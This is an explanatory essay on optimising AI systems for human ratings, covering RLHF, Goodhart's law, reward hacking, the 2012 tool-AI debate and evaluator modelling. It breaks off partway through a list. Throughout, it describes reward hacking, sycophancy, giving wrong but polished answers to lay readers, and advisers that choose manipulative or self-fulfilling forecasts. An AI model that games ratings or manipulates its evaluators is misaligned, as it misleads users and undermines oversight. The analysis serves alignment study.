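# Optimising AI systems for human assessment: why the score depends on people and on the world

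## Scoring an AI system by what people think of its work

Developers train many AI systems by giving each output a numerical score and making high-scoring outputs more likely. A formula computes the score for some tasks, but where nobody has a formula, a person has to judge whether the output is correct, persuasive or useful. A score based on such a judgement is a human-assessed objective, and the person who makes the judgement is the evaluator, who may be a paid annotator, a user of the product, a judge or a member of an audience. Developers commonly train the large language models behind chatbots this way, because no formula computes whether an answer to a question about a tenancy agreement, for example, is good.

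A program that plans routes for a delivery van might be scored on the length of the route. Computing the score requires only the route and a map. Anyone who adds up the distances gets the same total, whatever they hope or believe, and well-written directions don't change it. The same is true of a score that counts how many software tests a program passes.

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an AI system for a report on whether she should open a second shop, then rates its usefulness from 1 to 10. Her rating depends not only on the text but also on how much of it she reads, which errors she can spot, and whether she already wanted to expand. Her accountant might give the same report a different rating. A system looking for the shortest route searches over facts about roads, whereas one looking for the highest-rated report searches partly over facts about the baker, whether or not anybody intended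 it to. It may not need an explicit model of her to do this.

Scoring by formula also has problems. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that unit tests and mathematics checkers check only the final answer, so a system can pass with a lucky guess or invented reasoning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool-using models on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This result covers one model family under one protocol, and the survey treats it as suggestive only. Still, a bad test suite has the same faults for everybody, and a programmer can read and repair it, whereas nobody can read a human assessor's standards directly.

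### From the output to the rating, and beyond it

The baker reads some or all of the report and forms beliefs from it, such as that a second shop would be profitable or that the writer understands the trade. She then turns those beliefs into a rating. If the developer wanted a persuasive report, only the change in her beliefs matters. If the developer wanted a correct one, somebody has to compare her beliefs with the facts. If the developer wanted a useful one, it also matters what happens after she acts on those beliefs. She may sign a lease, and a year later the shop is making or losing money. That outcome depends partly on rents, rivals and the supply of competent bakers, so which report is most useful depends on the world as well as on its reader. She will usually have given her rating long before the outcome is known.

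It helps to distinguish three quantities. True quality is what the developer wants the score to measure, such as correctness or real benefit to the baker. The human rating is the number she gives. The third quantity is the prediction of a reward model, a network that predicts evaluators' judgements. Developers usually use a reward model in place of evaluators during training, because training needs a great many ratings and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The reward model's prediction is therefore the quantity that training directly increases.

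The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model that has already learned to continue text. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons to give any answer a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that annotators would probably choose. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. In this role the language model is called the policy, a rule that maps situations to outputs. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and its predictions are less reliable on strange ones. Training maximises the expected reward minus *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the original model. The divergence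 measures how much their output probabilities differ, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

RLHF can therefore go wrong because the reward model may mispredict the rating, or because the rating may not reflect the answer's quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the misprediction. Human labels cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, and then optimised policies against these smaller models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. With best-of-*n* sampling, in which the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α*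 − *βd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and *α* and *β* are fitted constants (this *β* is unrelated to the penalty). The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then declines. Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold score.

In that experiment, the gold model's verdict was the truth by definition. Gao and colleagues say their set-up did not cover a further mismatch, between the labels and what people actually want. Improving the reward model cannot remove that mismatch. A reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would reproduce every mistake the evaluators make, and the policy would be trained on those mistakes.

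### Goodhart's law

A score that rises while the thing it measures falls is a case of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when they are used for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a little too absolute. A measure that tracks quality tends to track it less well under optimisation, and how much less depends on the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

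Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and the hardest to avoid. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. For example, some reports get a 10 because the baker who rated them had slept well. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an illustration. Among ordinary answers, the longer ones may be better, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

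Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart, in which the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Suppose that being well informed tends to make answers both longer and better. Padding an answer then makes it longer but no better, whereas in the extremal case extra length did help up to a point. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own aims, knows the measure and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly apocryphal story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. By 2026, the taxonomy in the survey by Wang and colleagues included the manipulation of AI judges and the rewriting of tests.

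### The best of a hundred reports

Noise alone does surprisingly little harm. Suppose a report's score is its quality plus noise, where the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system writes 100 reports, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each have variance 1, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. The winner's expected quality is this score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). Gao and colleagues prove the general version of this rule. Here the share is one half, so the winner's expected quality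 is about 1.77.

| Reports to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if the developer could select on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score overstates quality by a factor of two in every row, yet quality keeps rising. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the estimate by halving the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, and its advice to "just use Bayes" is roughly this correction. Halving every score doesn't change which report wins, so it recovers none of the quality lost to noise. Worse evaluators also give the winner a higher score. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 100 reports has an expected score of about 5.6 and an expected quality of only 1.1.

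In this model, more selection never hurts. But Gao and colleagues saw their gold score start to fall, and concluded that something other than well-behaved noise must have been involved.

One candidate is error with a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. As a crude stand-in, suppose that one report in a thousand hits a blind spot and gains 50 points regardless of its quality. A batch of 100 has about a one in ten chance of containing such a report, which lowers the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to about 1.6. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten, and one of them is almost sure to win. The winner's expected quality is then only about 1.1, compared with 2.72 without the blind spot, so choosing from a hundred times as many reports gives a worse result on average.

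In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit. The KL penalty used in RLHF gives no guarantee against the catastrophic outcome. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, because making a rare, hugely overrated output slightly more likely barely increases the divergence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the effect of optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy.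 It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The results mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case on random text. That is some comfort about those two models, but little evidence about human ratings, which they did not test. Their reassuring theorems also assume that error is independent of quality, which they concede "seems to be violated in practice". (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation without this assumption.) The assumption looks especially doubtful for human evaluators, who tend to overrate reports that are fluent or agree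 with them, and a system can learn to produce such reports.

### Ten hours of effort

In the hundred reports the error was luck, but a writer can also cause error on purpose by working on presentation instead of quality. Suppose a writer has ten hours to divide between the two. An hour of improvement, such as checking the rents or ringing the suppliers, adds 1 to quality but only 0.6 to the score, because the baker notices only part of it. An hour of presentation adds 1 to the score and nothing to quality. With *h* hours of improvement, quality is *h* and the score is 0.6*h* + (10 − *h*), or 10 − 0.4*h*, so each hour moved from presentation to improvement lowers the score by 0.4. Maximising the score therefore means setting *h* = 0, which gives a score of 10 and a quality of 0, whereas maximising quality gives a score of 6 and a quality of 10.

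The score could have looked like an excellent measure of quality before anything was optimised for it. If all earlier writers had split their time evenly and differed only in how long they worked, a writer who worked *T* hours would have a quality of 0.5*T* and a score of 0.8*T*, a perfect correlation. A developer who checked the ratings against those writers would find nothing wrong with them. An earlier writer who worked ten hours would have a score of 8 and a quality of 5, while the optimised writer has a score of 10 and a quality of 0.

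The result is so extreme because each hour adds as much as the last. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) proves a corresponding result for people facing a classifier, who put all their effort into one feature when the cost of effort is linear and spread it out when the cost rises more steeply. If both activities have diminishing returns, so that *h* hours of improvement add √*h* to quality and 0.6√*h* to the score, and *p* hours of presentation add √*p* to the score, the score-maximising writer spends about 2.6 hours on real work. Quality is then 1.6, about half of the possible 3.2. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes the harsher outcome in general terms: when a proxy leaves out some attributes that people care about and optimisation against it converges, the missing attributes end up at their minimum, given certain conditions on which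 states are feasible.

The same pattern is known in economics, where *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that agents shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI. In its model, a system's behaviour responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true objective, and the evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality. The unmeasured dimensions get less effort than they should. Measured dimensions can also be distorted. If annotators struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward puts too much weight on pleasing, and Wang and Huang predict sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They conclude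 that distortion is inevitable, but their proof compares the system with an ideal allocation of effort, and a system that falls short of the ideal may still be considerably better than it was before training. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether optimisation leaves people worse off than no optimisation, which depends on numbers like the 0.6.

It also depends on what else the evaluator can see. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies a person with a fixed amount of effort and an evaluator who sees only certain features of the result. If the person can get better features by moving effort from the desired activity to an undesired one, no scoring rule that rewards higher features will induce the desired activity. This applies to the ten hours, where the only feature is the baker's impression and polish raises it faster than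 work does, so no rescaling of her ratings can help.

Scoring a further feature might make honest effort the better choice. The paper's example is a student who can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 0.6 to the test mark and 0.6 to the homework mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1 to only one of them. If the score is the sum of the two marks, studying adds 1.2 an hour and either dishonest activity adds 1. Studying raises each mark more slowly, but it raises the total faster because it improves both.

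### Reward hacking, and a test for gaming

The ten hours of polish are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score while true quality stays the same or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A score and a true objective form a hackable pair if, for some two policies, the score ranks one higher and the true objective ranks the other higher. The paper illustrates this with a cleaning robot in a house of three rooms that matter equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom alone is safe, since no plan that earns strictly more reward cleans fewer rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it cleans fewer rooms. Avoiding hackability is nearly impossible once the robot may also choose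 at random among actions, in any proportions. A pair is then unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant or both rank all policies identically.

By that definition, the score in the hundred-reports example is hackable too, since some report will score higher than a better one, even though picking the top scorer improved quality on average. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to what people usually complain about. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with true quality across the behaviour of some starting policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the score leaves true quality below that policy's level. The hundred reports with normal noise then don't count as reward hacking, but the ten-hours example does, at least when the starting policy is the evenly split writers, whose quality drops from 5 to 0. The definition suits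 human ratings rather well, because an evaluator's judgement normally correlates with the quality of ordinary work, and the question is what happens to that correlation when a system is optimised for the rating.

Formal definitions compare whole policies, but a simpler test for a single change to an output is whether it improves the work or only the evaluator's response to it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw this distinction in causal terms for people who adapt to a decision rule. An adaptation is improvement if it changes what the rule is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. In the baker's report, correcting the rent figure is improvement even if she never notices, while presenting the same figures in a more confident tone is gaming.

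A one-page summary is harder to classify as a change in quality or only in presentation. If she would otherwise have skipped the section on rents, the summary changes what she does with the report, and that is part of the quality of a report meant to be useful. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same reservation about AI reviewers of scientific papers. If a score changes while the scientific content stays the same, the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but we can't tell from the change alone whether the cause was clearer writing or manipulation. Anyone using this test must first decide what true quality includes.

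Designing a score that rewards improvement also requires causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues imagine an employer who screens programmers by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing more to pass the screen makes applicants better programmers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled people simply tend to contribute more. Past records can show the same correlation in either case. Checking whether the screened feature causes skill isn't enough, because rewarding a symptom of skill can still produce improvement when the easiest way to get the symptom is to acquire the skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the features. For the baker's report, the developer would need to know which changes to the text would leave her better off, which is what the developer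 hoped to avoid having to find out by using her rating.

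## The planning adviser: the 2012 argument over "tool AI"

A system that could predict how the baker would act on each version of her report, and what would result, could work out for itself which version would leave her better off. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a very capable system of this kind would be safe if it only gave advice. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research group concerned with the dangers of future AI. Yudkowsky, who worked there, replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Neither had such a system to experiment on, so they could only argue about designs. Much of the exchange concerns one step, the explanation that the system gives its user.

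### A program that displays its plan

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change a setting or ignore it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his definition of a tool as software that calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can always make the software display the result instead of acting on it.

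A year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had gone over the same idea in a call and a long series of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who defended the institute's work, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate systems that maximise something from systems that don't. Karnofsky answered with a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. If the baker asks how to raise her profits, the program works like this:

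1. It turns her request into a utility function *U*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number according to how well it meets the request.
2. For an action *a*, a prediction function *f* uses a fixed body of data *D* to predict the outcome, *f*(*a*, *D*).
3. The program goes through a fixed list of all possible actions, computes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) for each, and remembers the action with the highest value so far.
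4. It passes the winning action to a function called "report", which breaks the action into parts and displays the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions.

The baker can then add a constraint, such as no borrowing, and run the program again. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to do anything that people and computers at the time could not.

The program searches for the best action the baker could take, and doesn't compare ways of presenting a plan to see which she would like better. Karnofsky based his case for safety on this. He distinguished his tool from an "oracle", a question-answering AI that earlier writers had described as either a dangerous agent locked in a box or a system whose utility function rewards good answers. His tool might misinterpret a request and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect it to mislead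 anybody about the result, because doing so wouldn't increase anything the program maximises.

### The parts without a mechanism

Yudkowsky objected that the sketch relies on four components without explaining how any of them would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. He called these components "magical", meaning only that nobody had specified the mechanism.

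A planner can't actually loop over all possible actions. If a plan for the second shop consisted of 100 yes-or-no decisions, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible plans, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Real planners take shortcuts, such as Yudkowsky's example of weighted A*, a route-finding method that guarantees only that its route is within a known factor of the shortest. The plan the baker sees would therefore depend partly on which plans the shortcut finds easily, as well as on what she asked for.

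Explaining the recommendation is the harder part. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of continuations. An adviser might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even though no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expects that after users have had to take a dozen answers on faith, somebody will add a requirement that the plan be understandable. The program's objective then depends on human assessment, even though its original task was only to plan.

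Yudkowsky restates "explain the plan" as a procedure. The system models the user and the universe, predicts how closely the user's beliefs would match the universe after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis. This requires both an evaluator model, which is information inside a system that lets it predict how a given evaluator will respond to a given output, and a world model, which is information that lets it predict what follows from an action. The prediction function in Karnofsky's sketch has a world model, but the display, as he describes it, needs no evaluator model.

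### Three objectives for an explanation

Once a system chooses among explanations, somebody has to specify what makes one better than another. Yudkowsky considers the accuracy of the user's beliefs, the goodness of the outcome, and the user's happiness. Let *e* be an explanation, *B*(*e*) the user's beliefs after reading it, and *W*(*e*) what then happens in the world, including anything the user does in response.

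An accuracy objective rewards a close match between *B*(*e*) and *W*(*e*). Because the explanation affects both, the system can choose words that make the user's beliefs fit the world, as the designer intended, or words that change the world to fit those beliefs. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified version of an example by the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The adviser answers that he will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will take his own life when he reads this. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

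Ordinary ways of scoring forecasts don't prevent this. Suppose the patient has a 60% chance of recovery if he receives an honest forecast. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability of recovery and the outcome, which is 1 for recovery and 0 for death. The honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, while the fatal forecast has a penalty of practically zero. A confident forecast that somehow caused his recovery would do equally well, so accuracy alone gives the adviser no reason to prefer recovery. Penalties of this kind reward honest probabilities only when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome.

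The example of the patient is slightly unfair to accuracy as an objective. The claim that nothing can prevent his death is false, since he might have lived if given a different answer, and a score that also checked this claim would penalise it. But the adviser could probably produce the same reaction without making the claim. The example is also persuasive partly because the request treats a death as equivalent to a free cure.

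Another difficulty is deciding which beliefs to score. Every plan has far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the user needs to hear the ones that matter to her. In a comment under his reply, Yudkowsky imagines a plan that frees up large amounts of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. An adviser that doesn't know people value their music might never mention this, even if everything it did mention was accurate.

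If the objective is a good outcome, the system maximises some measure of the value of *W*(*e*), and the user's beliefs matter only because they affect what she does. Yudkowsky points out that such a system may tell her something false if acting on it leads to a result that meets the system's definition of good. If the objective is her happiness, he expects the system to pressure her to take drugs, among other things.

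Suppose a second shop would really earn the baker £10,000 a year, but she is so cautious that she will open one only if she expects at least £30,000. The adviser chooses among three reports.

| What the baker reads about the second shop | Error in her estimate | Extra profit next year | Her mood on reading it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would earn £10,000 a year | £0 | £0 | 5 |
| It would earn £30,000 a year | £20,000 | £10,000 | 7 |
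| It would earn nothing, because she already runs the best bakery in town | £10,000 | £0 | 9 |

A system that chooses by accuracy will pick the honest report, one that chooses by outcome will pick the exaggerated one, and one that chooses by her mood on reading will pick the flattering one. The system needs to know both how cautious she is and what the shop would earn to choose by outcome, but it can choose by mood knowing only what she likes to hear and nothing about the bakery trade.

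If she cares only about profit, the exaggerated report is arguably the best of the three, since it leaves her £10,000 richer. But suppose she also values her evenings, which the second shop would take up. Neither the adviser's measure nor its report includes this loss. With honest figures she would have refused, and her refusal would have protected her from the mistake in the measure. People want to see a plan before it is carried out so that they can refuse it, and an adviser that chooses its words by their results can talk them out of refusing. Restricting the adviser to true statements helps less than one might hope, because it still chooses which truths to include.

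### Advice that ignores its own effects

Karnofsky's answer to most of this was not to optimise the explanation. In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he worked through a version based on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy and "print" it using a fixed procedure not driven by any utility function. Similarly fixed tools would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

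Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its sensory inputs using arbitrary programs. Nobody knows which part of such a program, if any, represents a shop or a lease, so a fixed printing procedure would have nothing readable to print. One commenter thought he was exaggerating, because people could sample the futures that these programs predict, such as likely future versions of Wikipedia, and look for the policy's effects there. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build a different planner whose reasoning people could read without another algorithm to model what they understand, but he thought this would be hard at the least.

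Karnofsky's best evidence was ordinary software. Google Maps doesn't work out a route the way a driver would, and its raw calculations would mean nothing to most drivers, but its map lets them understand and check its suggestions. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its recommendations were very hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good interfaces for explaining them, but neither man had checked.

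Another commenter offered a better reason to doubt the comparison. Google's programmers knew that every answer would be a route, so they could decide in advance how to display one. Nobody can do this for an adviser that handles any kind of problem, because the program itself has to work out what would be useful to show. Karnofsky's argument doesn't cover chatbots trained with RLHF, even when they only give advice, because RLHF optimises the wording itself.

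Even a fixed display may not be enough. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the prediction function should predict what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs it. Suppose the plan is to close the bakery. Carrying it out would ruin the baker, but reading it might scare her into working harder and raise her profits. A program that predicts the effects of its output could rank this plan first, even while displaying it in the plainest possible format. To avoid this, the program has to evaluate each plan as if someone carried it out, and ignore the effects of showing it to anyone.

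A later commenter proposed an adviser along these lines. It would answer questions of the form "What could this person do to achieve that?" by reasoning as if it controlled the person's choices, and then write out the plan according to predefined rules. The commenter admitted that neither part is easy. A plan made this way may depend on things the baker would never do, such as working every night for a year. The designers could add facts about what she is willing to do, but they would have to leave out how she reacts to the wording. Such an adviser wouldn't manipulate her on purpose, but it could still give her a bad plan. One commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out that people who follow a long and clever plan without understanding it may cause something they never intended.

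Yudkowsky said that he wasn't claiming any particular failure was certain, and that he hadn't made much progress on stating precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Karnofsky's proposal depends on that gain. The baker's approval adds a good deal if she understands the plan and the program has not selected its wording to persuade her. The proposal is most convincing for problems like route planning, where both conditions are realistic.

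### Search with and without a plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that leaving out explicit goals doesn't make a tool safe if it contains a strong enough search. A search needs a criterion of success, and a powerful search may satisfy that criterion in a way nobody intended. It may also have to manage its own work, and getting more computing power could help it reach a solution. The criterion then works much like a goal. Tallinn had made a related point in 2011, suggesting that an oracle might have the implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true.

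Defenders of tools reply that a tool does nothing until somebody asks it a question. They add that anyone can pause an ordinary constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, and predict its next steps. That is reassuring for code that people wrote and can read, but much less so for a large neural network. In Bostrom's sense even Google Maps has a goal, roughly to put the best route on the screen, and it is harmless because its criterion covers only routes. But if a criterion covers the reader's response, the search can raise the score by changing the reader.

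This last problem doesn't require a planning system. Suppose a developer shows the three reports in the table to a thousand bakers like her, collects their ratings straight after they read, and trains a system to write more of whatever scores best. If the ratings depend on the bakers' mood, the system will learn to flatter without ever planning anything or predicting what a baker would do next. (How much it must model the evaluator to score well is a separate, more formal question.) Self-fulfilling forecasts can arise in the same way. If hopeless forecasts make some patients give up, those forecasts come true more often than they otherwise would, and training on accuracy will favour them.

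Other parts of the argument do need foresight. Training on immediate ratings is not particularly likely to teach a system that an exaggerated profit forecast would make the baker richer, because the score doesn't include next year's profit. A planner could predict the profit and choose the exaggeration on its first attempt. The patient's adviser also has to predict his reaction if nobody has received such an answer before, and acquiring computing power as a step towards an answer is by definition a plan.

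The designer of a planner can also, at least in principle, remove the message's effects from the prediction function. A system trained on human ratings has no such function to edit, because those effects reach it through the ratings. Its designer has to change what people score instead, for example by having them approve each step before they see where it leads.

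## When a high score requires a model of the evaluator

A system trained on ratings can raise them through a fixed habit alone. If annotators tend to prefer long, confident answers, training will make the system's answers longer and more confident, whoever reads them. The system then reflects what annotators prefer in general, but it may contain nothing that distinguishes one annotator from another or predicts how anybody will respond to a particular answer. A human-assessed objective therefore does not strictly require a model of the evaluator, since a fixed habit can achieve a decent score, or the highest possible one if everyone likes the same answers.

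As Wang and colleagues point out, the usual form of RLHF combines many people's judgements into one number, and the policy can raise that number through habits that reliably won approval during training, such as an authoritative tone. A model of the evaluator is useful only if predicting a particular person's response gives a higher score than the best of these habits.

### Two kinds of reader

Suppose half of a system's evaluators are experts and half are lay readers. The system can answer each question correctly, or it can give a polished answer that is wrong. Experts rate the correct answer 1 and the polished one 0. Lay readers rate the correct answer 0.5, because they find it hard to follow, and the polished one 1.

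| What the system does | Rating from experts | Rating from lay readers | Average rating | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Always gives the polished answer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Fits the answer to the reader | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% |

A system that ignores the reader can't average more than 0.75, even if it picks at random between the two answers. A system that averages more must be varying its answers with the reader, so a score above 0.75 does require a model of the evaluator. Going from 0.75 to 1 also makes half of the answers wrong, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would see an improvement.

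Let *r*(*e*, *y*) be the rating that evaluator *e* gives to output *y*. The most that a system can gain by knowing its evaluator is

E*ₑ*[max*ᵧ* *r*(*e*, *y*)] − max*ᵧ* E*ₑ*[*r*(*e*, *y*)],

which is the average of each evaluator's highest rating, minus the highest average rating that any single output can get. In the example this is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. A model therefore pays only if evaluators differ, the system can tell them apart, and their ratings vary with the output. The differences must also affect which output is best. If experts simply gave every answer 0.2 less than lay readers did, knowing who was reading would earn nothing.

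The gain also depends on which answers the system can write. If it could write a correct answer that lay readers also rated 1, it could give that answer to everyone and would need no model of the evaluator. It might instead write a correct technical version for experts and a correct plain version for lay readers. That would require a model of the evaluator, much as good teaching requires an understanding of what students know.

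Fitting the answer to the evaluator can make a system more accurate. If one evaluator in five is an expert, a system that gives everyone the same kind of answer scores highest with the polished one, which averages 0.8 and is never correct. A system that fits its answers to the evaluator averages 1 and gives correct answers to the experts, who would notice errors. The gain from modelling the evaluator is largest when a third of evaluators are experts, because always giving the polished answer and always giving the correct one then score equally well.

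Real systems have to guess from cues such as vocabulary whether a reader is an expert. Suppose there are equal numbers of experts and lay readers, and the system guesses correctly with probability *a* for both groups. Its average rating is then 0.25 + 0.75*a*, which exceeds the 0.75 from always answering honestly once *a* is above two thirds. At 70% accuracy the average is 0.775, so the system scores slightly higher than it would by answering honestly, even though half of its answers are now wrong.

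A developer can remove the gain by removing the cues about who will rate the answer. If the system knows nothing about the annotators, training can't reward it for tailoring answers to them, and in the example the best it can do is answer correctly. This is harder when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as with the simulated chatbots, discussed later, that learned to target susceptible users. Hiding the reader also stops the system from learning to explain things differently to a beginner and a specialist.

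### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that anything that controls a system well has to model it. In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability and equals −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), summed over the possible outcomes *z*. It is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They proved that the simplest regulator to reach the minimum always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state.

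The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers their entropy. But an optimal regulator's entropy is already as low as possible, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and using just one of them would do equally well.

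For the two kinds of reader, the state is who is reading, the action is the answer, and the outcome is the rating. Either habit produces two equally common ratings, so its entropy is one bit. Fitting the answer to the reader always produces a 1, so its entropy is zero and the theorem picks out this policy. But a system that wrote gibberish for everyone and always got 0 would also have zero entropy. The gibberish would even count as a model of the readers, because a constant is also a function of the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, likewise object that a policy that does the same thing in every state passes as a model.

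The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the state, as if each question came with a note of the reader's qualifications. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these "unnecessarily complex".

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the original theorem shows only that a good regulator behaves as if it worked out the state and then chose an action, not that it does so internally. He then looked for conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. His main change was to have the information arrive in two parts. The regulator sees the first part, keeps a summary of it, and must act on that summary when the second part arrives.

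Suppose a user's first message hints at whether she is an expert. The system keeps a summary of the message, and later she asks a question. With the ratings in the table, the correct answer has the higher expected rating whenever the probability that she is an expert exceeds one third. If every question has this same threshold, the summary only has to record whether the probability is above or below it.

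Suppose the rating *c* that lay readers give to correct answers varies by topic. The correct answer then has the higher expected rating when the probability exceeds (1 − *c*)/(2 − *c*). This threshold is one half when *c* is 0 and one fifth when *c* is 0.75, so a system that may face any topic has to store the probability itself.

Wentworth's general result has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
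- It has to keep information from one instalment until the next.
- It keeps as little information as it can.
- The later information can set so many different tasks that any two different beliefs about the state call for different actions in at least one of them.

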